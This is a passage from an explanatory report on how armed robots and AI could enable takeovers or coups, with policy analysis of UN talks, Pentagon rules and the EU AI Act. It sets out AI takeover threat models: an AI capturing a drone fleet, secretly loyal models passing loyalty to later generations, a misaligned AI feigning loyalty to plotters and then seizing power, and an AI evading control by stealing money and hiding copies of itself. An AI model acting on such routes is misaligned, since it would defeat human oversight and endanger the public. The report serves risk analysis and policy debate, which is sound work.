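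| An AI that hardly needs them | 10% | 90% | 95% | 9% | 9.5% |
| No attempt | 0% | Not relevant | Not relevant | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, the fleet doubles the risk. In the second, the AI is much more dangerous, but the fleet adds only half a percentage point because the AI would probably have won without it. In the third, the fleet adds nothing by this route, however large it is, though it could still cause an accident or help human coup leaders.

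Preventing an attempt is therefore the better way to reduce the risk in the second row. Halving the chance of an attempt would cut the risk from 9.5% to 4.75%, whereas removing the fleet would cut it only to 9%. In the first row, either measure alone would cut the risk from 4% to 2%.

The table assumes the fleet doesn't affect whether the AI makes an attempt. But an AI that weighs its chances might wait if it expected to succeed 20% of the time and act if it expected 40%. If the fleet raised the chance of an attempt from 10% to 15%, the total risk in the first row would be 6%, three times the risk without a fleet.

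The table also assumes that the AI gets control of the fleet, when the fleet might stay on the human side. Armed robots could shoot down hostile drones, guard power stations or help soldiers retake a data centre. Suppose that a fleet under human control would cut the AI's chance of success from 20% to 10%, while a fleet under the AI's control would raise it to 40% as before. If the AI had a one in four chance of getting control, its overall chance of success would be

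(0.25 × 40%) + (0.75 × 10%) = 17.5%.

With a 10% chance of an attempt, the total risk would be 1.75%, slightly less than the 2% without any fleet. On these numbers, the fleet makes a takeover more likely only if the AI has more than a one-in-three chance of capturing it. Whether armed robots increase the danger may therefore depend more on how well their owners can keep control of them than on how many there are.

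The calculation also leaves out the harm from failed attempts. In the first row of the table, the chance of a failed attempt falls from 8% to 6% when the AI has a fleet, but a failed attempt with thousands of armed drones could kill far more people than one without them.

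## Could a small group of people seize power with armed robots?

An AI that wanted to use a fleet of armed robots would first have to get control of it. A president or a general might already have that control and could turn the fleet against their own country. Robots might also obey an order to take part in a coup, which human soldiers can refuse.

### Why rulers need soldiers who obey

Nobody can hold a capital city alone. The leaders of a coup need officers to pass on their orders and soldiers to block the roads, occupy the television station and arrest the ministers. Any of these people can refuse, stall or warn the other side. Even dictators rely on other people to stay in power, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

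Soldiers' choices also depend on what they expect other soldiers to do. A captain who expects the rest of the army to join a coup is more likely to go along with it than one who expects it to fail. According to Forethought, mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 failed largely because officers refused to attack the Russian parliament. Eight senior figures, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building while thousands of supporters gathered outside. The plotters, who formally commanded one of the largest armies in the world, planned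 to storm the building on the night of August 20. Officers of Alpha, a KGB special forces unit with a leading part in the assault, refused to go in, and army commanders held back as well. The next day the defence minister withdrew the troops, and the coup collapsed. The plotters' own hesitation also contributed to the failure.

The need for soldiers makes a coup harder but does not prevent one. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so plotters have often found enough people to obey them. Leaders can also replace those who refuse. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and the army attacked anyway.

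### What changes when robots replace soldiers

This check on power could weaken long before robots become fully autonomous. If every drone needs its own pilot, an attack with 10,000 drones needs 10,000 willing people. If each operator can direct 100 drones, the same attack needs only 100. A plotter might be able to find 100 loyal people, but finding 10,000 would be much harder. If the drones select their own targets, a single commander might be enough.

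Technicians could also refuse to load or charge the machines, but they might not learn of a coup in time to stop it. A technician who charges drones every evening doesn't need to know what they will be used for the next morning, and a coup may be over within a day or two.

A coup leader therefore needs much less from robots than an AI would need to survive without people. The robots have to work for only a few days, and people can keep running the power stations and factories. Keeping power is harder, since workers can strike and technicians can stop repairing the drones. Forethought thinks a new ruler could eventually replace these people and the supporters who helped in the coup. That would take robots with far better hands than today's.

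### Three ways AI could help plotters

In an April 2025 Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three developments that would make AI-enabled coups more likely: AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI. In all three cases, they assume AI far more advanced than any that existed at the time. It would outperform the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers. They acknowledge broad disagreement about whether and when such AI will arrive, but say many researchers and industry leaders think it could plausibly happen within five or ten years.

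In Forethought's military example, a country in a worsening conflict with a rival hurries to replace its soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations, which could let him stage a coup even if he wasn't planning one when he bought them.

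Armed robots are essential to this example because they replace soldiers who might have refused orders. But even without armed robots, a president could replace civil servants with obedient AI and use it to monitor opponents, enforce laws selectively against them and weaken the bodies that run elections. Armed robots would become useful if people resisted in the streets.

**Hidden loyalty.** An AI system could also be secretly loyal to someone. Suppose the head of an AI company replaces his engineers with AI systems that do whatever he asks. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation passes the loyalty on to the one after it. Eventually the company's AI runs military robots, which pass every security test and then seize the capital on his orders.

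Researchers have already trained AI models to hide a goal until they can act on it. Forethought accepts that this deception is still basic and easy to discover, and that it would currently be very difficult to build into a prominent system unnoticed. Detection methods may also improve. If an AI were secretly loyal to the company's head, armed robots would let him use force at once. Without them, the AI could still mislead his opponents with bad advice.

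A few executives or officials might have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's. They could use it to hack into an army's robots, disable some and take over others. That plan depends on armed robots the army already owns, but the group could also build its own. In one of Forethought's examples, a company has openly built factories and general-purpose robots on a huge scale. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones. Timothy B. Lee objects that nobody could build a robot army in secret. The example partly answers this objection, because the factories would operate legally and openly until they switched to making drones.

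Exclusive access to AI can be dangerous without any armed robots. Forethought imagines a head of state who uses AI to win landslide elections and then to carry out a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power. He invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. In another example, a group of officers hacks the AI adviser that most of the military uses and has it tell everyone that the army broadly supports their coup. The officers succeed by deceiving human soldiers about what other soldiers will do.

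### Would a few battalions of robots be enough?

Forethought argues that plotters wouldn't need to control a whole army, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers. Three battalions of 800 would total 2,400 people, less than 0.2% of the roughly 1.3 million in the active US armed forces. If the same proportion holds for machines, a country could be at risk after automating very little of its army.

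However, a robot battalion may be worse than a human one at keeping other forces out. Soldiers often hesitate to fire on their comrades, which helps plotters, but loyal troops would have less reason to hesitate before destroying robots. They would also learn little from the robots about whether the rest of the army supported the coup, whereas a human battalion changing sides suggests that others may follow. A small robot force would probably have to win quickly, by capturing or killing the government before loyal troops could organise.

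### A drone army with too few people in charge

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that autocracies need people to carry out their orders, that there are limits to how inhumane people are willing to be, and that AI could remove those limits. He was particularly worried about the use of AI for mass surveillance, mass propaganda, fully autonomous weapons and strategic decision-making.

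Amodei considers AI mass surveillance and AI propaganda entirely illegitimate when a government uses them on its own people. He finds it harder to draw a line for autonomous weapons and AI strategic decision-making, because both have legitimate uses in defending democracies. His main fear is having too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

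He repeated this in an interview with CBS News during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. He said democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons, as distinct from the partially autonomous ones in Ukraine, because their adversaries might have them. He objected that AI was too unreliable, and he also worried about oversight. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no*, he described an army of 10 million drones coordinated by a few people or even one.

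Ten million is more realistic than it sounds, since factories already make more drones than that each year, although most are not weapons. The hard part would be letting one person command that many, because the groups of drones that can be coordinated today are far smaller.

In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that professionally trained humans would be more likely to object to. He again defended using autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, giving Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example, but saw no justification for using them against Americans.

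A future coup leader could use the same large drone fleet that a democracy had built to deter an autocratic enemy. Amodei acknowledges this conflict in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that reducing some of the dangers could increase others. A balance of power between countries wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. He warns that several rival powers could each have AI strong enough to deter the others while repressing their own people, who would have no comparable AI to resist with.

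Amodei has a stake in this argument because he runs a company that sells AI to governments and was fighting one of them over the company's right to restrict military use. But he also argues for limits on companies like his own. He suggests they could publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware privately, and he doesn't think it's safe to entrust such powerful AI entirely to either companies or governments.

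### Slow adoption and rival forces

Armies may adopt autonomous weapons slowly. Generals have reason to distrust a machine that might shoot their own troops, and many would dislike a system that let a politician bypass them. Forethought also expects caution, but thinks competition between countries will overcome it because millions of AI researchers, each smarter than a human, would improve weapons so quickly that any army without autonomous weapons would fall behind. This argument depends on the same advanced AI as the rest of the report. If AI progress is slower, armies will have more time to test their robots and keep people in the chain of command.

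Slow adoption gives less protection if the first robots are deployed near the seat of government. Forethought suggests that a head of state could abuse the rules for buying weapons to build a personal guard. A few thousand robots around the presidential palace could matter more to a coup than a much larger number on a distant border.

Another defence is to divide robots among rival services. If the army, navy and police have separate robots and commanders, a plotter who controls one fleet must also contend with the others. Forethought recommends leaving small groups of robots under lower-ranking officers, so that a general would still have to persuade human subordinates before using a large force. Alternatively, any order to a large group could require approval from several people. Both arrangements restore the need for human cooperation that robots would otherwise remove, but they slow the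 response somewhat.

Separate fleets are a better safeguard against a rebellious general than against a president, because a president has authority over all of them. Fleets from different manufacturers can also share a weakness. If the engineers who built the army's and navy's drones all used the same AI model, a secret loyalty or security flaw from that model could appear in both fleets. Forethought therefore wants armies to use several independent AI developers as well as several manufacturers.

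### Robots that refuse unlawful orders

Developers could also try to build armed robots that refuse orders as a human soldier might. According to Forethought, today's military AI only follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want future autonomous systems to refuse illegal orders even when a military leader insists they are legal. Amodei would require autonomous weapons to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers rather than blindly follow commands.

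A robot trained to refuse to take part in a coup could be a better safeguard than a soldier in some respects. Nobody could bribe it or threaten its family, and it wouldn't obey out of fear of a court martial. If the training worked, every copy of the robot would refuse to take part.

It would be difficult to tell the robot which orders were unlawful, though. Suppose a president says that foreign agents have taken over parliament and orders robots to clear the building. Parliament says it has just removed the president from office. A robot outside has to judge which of them holds lawful authority, perhaps with only the information the president's staff have sent it. The president could also use AI to write a legal justification designed to persuade the robot.

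Forethought considers three ways to handle unclear cases, and each creates a new problem:

- The robot could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules. The writers would then have great power, because their intentions might not be apparent to anyone else who read the text.
- It could predict how a committee or court would rule. But if every robot deferred to the committee, the committee could stage a coup. Human armies would probably ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed the right to govern.
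- It could interpret the rules for itself. Someone might then find a loophole that no one had anticipated, and the robot would have to recognise that using it was unreasonable.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't choose between these options, but they recommend testing the rules against a huge number of strange cases before anyone relies on them. Testing would matter more for robots than for soldiers because copies of the same system are likely to make the same mistake. In Moscow in 1991, some units obeyed the order to enter the city while others refused to storm parliament, but identical robots might all have responded to each order in the same way.

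### The dilemma of a weapon that can say no

Even if robots could recognise unlawful orders, it isn't obvious that they should be able to refuse them. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute writes that an autonomous weapon that can disobey its user may become an intelligent weapon that nobody can correct, but one that can't disobey removes an existing barrier to atrocities.

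To refuse an order to fire on parliament, a robot has to put its own judgement above its commander's. A misaligned or mistaken robot could use the same ability to reject a lawful order to retreat. Making robots more obedient therefore reduces the danger from the robots themselves but increases the danger from coup leaders.

A commenter in the online discussion *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* replied that a design dilemma isn't by itself a reason against building such weapons. The commenter argued that different developers will choose different answers, and that critics need to show those answers would make the weapons less ethical than the alternatives. This is fair, and armies already face a version of the dilemma with soldiers, whom they train to obey almost every order but expect to refuse a criminal one. But developers would not be choosing freely,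 because a government that buys weapons has an obvious reason to prefer ones that obey it.

Part of the dilemma disappears if a robot may refuse an order to attack, such as an order to fire on a crowd, but must immediately obey any order to stop. Forethought suggests a remote off-switch with fixed programming, so that it would work even if the robot's AI had learned the wrong behavior in training.

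Someone has to control the shutdown switch, and a plotter who got hold of it could turn off the robots defending the government and leave his own running. A foreign enemy would want it too. Amodei suggests giving it to judges or a legal review panel, which would keep it away from the commander who gives the orders. But during a coup, the judges or panel members would have to act within hours, and they might be under arrest.

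### Does this still depend on general-purpose AI?

This is the best argument so far for treating armed robots as a distinct takeover risk. Making general-purpose AI safe in the usual sense wouldn't remove the danger, because the robots could carry out a coup by doing exactly what their users wanted. Perfect obedience would make the coup easier, since the robots would replace people who might have refused to help.

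The more people the plotters wanted to replace, the more general-purpose AI they would need. A coup with no human helpers would need a great deal, because the robots would have to search buildings, arrest the right people, deal with crowds and respond to unexpected events, and narrow software can't do that.

Armed robots could let a small group stage a coup with fewer helpers. The robots have no goals or long-term plans of their own, but the plotters would supply both. A few hundred loyal soldiers could make the arrests while drones running narrow AI attacked anyone who tried to enter the capital. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that machine learning is already allowing weapons to replace soldiers in many battlefield roles. They are concerned with war between states, but the same substitution would reduce the number of people a plotter had to persuade.

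Armed robots with only narrow AI could help plotters carry out a coup, but they probably wouldn't be enough on their own. There is no known case of plotters using robots to replace soldiers who refused to take part. The evidence comes from past coups, in which soldiers' obedience clearly mattered, and from reasoning about machines that don't yet exist.

If the plotters did use general-purpose AI, they might not stay in charge. Forethought warns that they could unwittingly rely on a misaligned system that only pretended to be loyal. The coup might succeed at first, but the AI could then take power from them.

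## Would limits on autonomous weapons reduce the risk of takeover?

Armed robots could help carry out a coup by doing exactly what their users wanted, and two automated air defences could start a war without any general-purpose AI. Both dangers would remain even if every general-purpose AI were safe, so in that sense armed robots are a distinct risk and need some safeguards of their own. But a rule that protects civilians in war can do little to prevent a takeover.

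### Practice for governing more advanced AI

One argument for limiting autonomous weapons is that governing them would be practice for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Anthony Aguirre made this argument in 2020 in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*.

He sees several parallels between the two technologies. Countries may race to build either one because each fears coming second, and they may neglect safety as a result. They will probably keep their work secret. Developers can't fully predict what the systems will do, and it is hard to say who is responsible when one does harm. Early versions are dangerous because they make mistakes, such as a drone taking a school bus for a troop carrier. As the systems improve, their competence becomes the danger, as with a drone that never misses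 and is sent by the wrong person.

Aguirre also argues that talks on weapons would make rival armies practise working out together which decisions people may hand over to machines. Bodies that deal with civilian AI, such as the OECD, tend to leave out military questions so that their members can agree more easily. Those questions would matter most if great powers raced to build AGI, and he doubts that institutions able to handle them could appear quickly. He thought autonomous weapons were the easiest place to start because AI researchers and the public disliked them and few companies made money from them. One survey he cites found 61% of people opposed to their use and 22% in favour, though campaigners against the weapons commissioned it.

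He wants to ban only some autonomous weapons. A treaty could begin with small anti-personnel drones, which he considers easy to abuse and of little military value to major powers. It would allow most missile defences, and countries would negotiate over the weapons in between. They could also agree on rules about exports, tracking and human control for the weapons that remained legal.

One commenter on the essay objected that a ban on autonomous weapons is the wrong kind of practice for AGI, since the aim with AGI is to develop it safely rather than prohibit it. Aguirre replied that armies could still practise on non-lethal systems and defences. The commenter also doubted that the 1997 landmine treaty had taught anyone much about coordinating on AGI. Aguirre thought biological weapons were a better comparison, and that the Biological Weapons Convention had taught governments something about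 controlling dangerous technology. But that convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining it. Another commenter suspected that autonomous weapons would be easier to develop in secret than chemical or nuclear ones.

Aguirre's claim that weapons are the easy case has become less plausible. The first commenter predicted that agreement would become harder as the weapons proved more useful in battle. Since then, the war in Ukraine has shown how useful drones are when they can finish an attack after losing their control link, and the biggest military powers have resisted binding rules. If weapons were the easiest place to start, agreement on AGI is likely to be harder.

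### The case against a ban

Kyle Bogosian argued in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, a 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people worried about AI shouldn't spend effort trying to stop autonomous weapons. He had served in a field artillery unit and had just begun work on a research proposal for the Army Research Office. He said the proposal had not affected his views.

Bogosian thinks critics imagine soldiers as more reflective than they are. When an artillery unit is called on, an officer requests support, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew fires. Nobody in the chain stops to consider whether the killing is moral. If innocent people die, the blame often falls on a commander whose procedures were bad, and Bogosian thinks it could fall on an engineer in the same way.

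This seems right about routine fire in wartime, but a coup isn't routine. Each person in that chain could still refuse if the coordinates were those of their own parliament, as the Alpha officers did in Moscow in 1991. Soldiers who almost always follow procedure can therefore still be an important safeguard against a coup.

Bogosian also questions whether robots would make war deadlier overall. Assuming that half of war deaths are civilian, he calculated that robots would raise total casualties only if the difference to governments between losing an army of people and losing an equivalent army of machines exceeded a third of the total cost of war. He adds that remotely controlled weapons also spare soldiers. A ban on autonomy would therefore leave much of the temptation to start wars in place.

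His doubts that a ban could work are harder to answer. He describes the research on arms control as mixed at best, and says it seems to work only while the weapons are not vital to national security. Aguirre's plan partly avoids this problem by starting with weapons that major powers can do without. But the most useful weapons to a coup leader or a power-seeking AI would be a large fleet that a country relies on for its defence, which is also what a government would be least willing to give up.

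Bogosian argues that denying autonomous weapons to a very advanced unfriendly AI would make little difference, because it could also use manipulation, hacking, biotechnology or robots it had built itself. This is a good argument about a superintelligence, but not about a weaker AI that still needs somebody else's army. He also expects a robot that reasons as well as a soldier to be as suspicious of strange orders, but the narrow software in today's drones doesn't assess orders this way.

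He would rather see researchers help armies test their systems than see the weapons banned. He argues that no other use of AI will face such strict demands for safety and ethics, and that the resulting standards could spread to civilian AI. Armies have strong reasons to want weapons that work, but they may not want outside help on the researchers' terms, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon.

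Campaigning for a ban also takes effort that could go elsewhere. The commenter who had doubted Aguirre's practice argument wanted campaigners to compare autonomous weapons with other new military technology, such as hypersonic missiles and AI cyberweapons. Another commenter worried that robots could keep autocrats in power without popular support, which might be one of their most troubling effects, but added that anyone persuaded by the danger of lasting totalitarianism might do better to work on surveillance or global governance. This trade-off matters more for a small charity than for governments, because the diplomats who negotiate about weapons would rarely be testing language models otherwise.

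### Two more years of talks in Geneva

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member countries that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft parts of a possible agreement "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts therefore didn't have to decide whether the agreement would be legally binding.

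Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the experts agreed on a text in early September 2026. Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* quotes the German foreign ministry describing a two-part approach, in which countries would ban weapons entirely beyond human control and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions.

In November the convention held a review conference, which takes place about every five years. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on firm rules, but the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that delegates reached a compromise early on November 21, which gives the experts until 2028 to "elaborate" an agreement. The experts must also recommend whether it should be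 binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

More than 95 countries supported a treaty at the conference, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules, and Head Topics reports that the United States had wanted the next stage to last five years. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

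No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where large majorities have backed action on autonomous weapons for years. In 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on them by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, the United Nations reported. It adopted the next one on December 1, 2025, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states voted for a new resolution in the First Committee, which handles disarmament before the full Assembly votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

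These resolutions are not binding. Stop Killer Robots has suggested that the Assembly could instead host negotiations on a treaty. Countries could then agree on one without American or Russian consent, but it would bind only those that joined, and the countries with the largest arsenals might not join. The landmine treaty has this problem, since China, Russia and the United States never joined.

Even a binding agreement might do little to reduce the risk of takeover. The 2025 resolution, as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), lists an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons to armed groups. That list covers a flash war but not a coup. According to Head Topics, campaigners have repeatedly complained that the talks pay too little attention to governments using such weapons on their own people. The planned agreement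 is mainly about applying the laws of war, which cover armed conflicts, and a coup that met little resistance might end before it qualified as an armed conflict.

In a separate vote on nuclear weapons, the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, including any that use AI (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). Six of the nine nuclear-armed countries voted against it: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Britain, France and the United States had jointly committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of launch decisions, so a vote against the resolution doesn't prove that a country plans to automate them.

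### American and European rules

The January 2023 edition of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so a commander could exercise judgment by choosing where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

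The directive also requires realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, protection against tampering and hacking, and clear ways for operators to switch functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or prompt its operator for further instructions. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. Some supervised defences are exempt, including those that protect a base against a sudden missile attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military urgently needs a weapon.

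These requirements could reduce accidents and make hijacking harder. They offer less protection against a president who wants to misuse the weapons, because everyone in the review process works for him. They are also internal policy rather than law, so an administration can rewrite them without Congress. The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 may remove the 2023 requirements.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is a broad law on AI, but Article 2(3) excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as armies. A system that also has a civilian or police use remains covered. If a country lent a military surveillance drone to its police, the Act would apply to the police work.

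EU lawmakers explain in the Act's preamble that international law is the more appropriate framework for AI used in lethal force. General international law applies to autonomous weapons, but negotiators in Geneva have put off more specific rules until at least 2028. Until then, national governments, which also buy the weapons, will make most decisions about military AI in Europe.

### Matching safeguards to routes

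The table compares five kinds of safeguard across the four routes. "Armed robots alone" covers flash war, mass killing and dependence on narrow software.

| Safeguard | Armed robots alone | General-purpose AI without robots | General-purpose AI with a fleet | People using robots to seize power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of attacks | Slows a flash war if people have the time and information to refuse | No direct effect | Helps unless the AI deceives the person approving or forges the approval | Helps if many people must approve |
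| Limits on fleet size | Limit mass killing, but a small clash could still escalate | No direct effect | Leave the AI less to capture, and defenders less to use against it | Help little if a small force near the capital is enough |
| Separate suppliers and commands | Stop one fault from spreading through a whole army | Little effect | Make it harder to capture everything at once | Help against a general, less against a president |
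| Secure software | Keeps hackers from starting an attack, but doesn't prevent honest errors | Helps only if it extends to civilian networks | Makes hijacking harder, but not if the army has put the AI in command | Stops plotters who would have to hack the fleet |
| Testing of general-purpose models | No effect on narrow software | May expose a dangerous model before release | May keep a dangerous model out of command | May find a hidden loyalty, but not prevent open obedience to a ruler |

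Requiring human approval of attacks would affect more of the takeover routes that involve weapons than other limits would, but only if the approval is more than a formality. If the law required a person to approve every strike, and each approval took 30 seconds, one operator could approve 120 strikes an hour. A plotter would need only 100 loyal operators to approve 12,000 an hour. To restore the protection that a human army gives, the rule would have to require many more approvers, or approvers who don't answer to the same commander.

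Plotters would also be willing to break the rule, since a coup is already illegal. A limit on how an army may use its drones is therefore weaker than a limit on what the drones can do. An army could remove a limit on use just by giving a drone like the Altius new instructions. Aguirre notes a similar problem with non-lethal robots, which could become lethal if someone put the same software on different hardware.

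### Why a ban would miss an AI that acts through networks

A ban on autonomous attack applies only when a machine selects a target and uses force without a person's decision. An AI that took over through networks might never do this. It could steal money, rent servers, pay couriers, mislead officials and hide copies of itself without firing a weapon. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could have done so just as easily if every country had given up autonomous weapons.

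In November, the ICRC said that rules on autonomous weapons were urgent because AI systems were showing the potential to act beyond the control of people who develop, test or use them (ABC Color, *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante*, 2026). That is a good reason not to put such systems in charge of weapons, but a weapons treaty would not cover AI systems that have no weapons.

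A ban on autonomous weapons could indirectly reduce the risk of takeover by leaving fewer automated fleets for an AI to capture. But it would probably still allow remotely controlled drones, and an AI that broke into a control station could take the pilot's place and order attacks without any human decision. A country could therefore comply with the ban and still own an arsenal that an AI could use. For these drones, secure control links would matter more than legal category.

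### Why testing models would not prevent a flash war

Testing general-purpose models has the opposite weakness, because it misses dangers from weapons that don't use those models. In the earlier example of two countries on a disputed coast, the weapons ran narrow software that compared sensor readings with a set of rules. Even a perfect test of language models would not have found the problem. Such tests would have helped only if one of the armies had put a general-purpose model in command.

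Testing the weapons' own software is more useful, but each country can properly test only its own side. The northern engineers can confirm that their system returns fire at a radar that guides an attack, and the southern engineers can confirm that theirs responds to the loss of a radar. Both systems pass, but the war starts because of how their rules interact, and each army keeps its rules secret so that the other can't exploit them. If each side had 20 types of automated weapon, there would be 400 pairings, without counting the effects of jamming, bad weather or software updates.

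The two governments could reduce the danger without revealing their software. They could keep automated weapons farther apart, set up a direct line between commanders, or agree that a system that has lost only a machine must wait for a person's approval before firing back. Waiting would put a country at a disadvantage if the attack were real, so neither is likely to accept the last rule unless it can check that the other has accepted it too.
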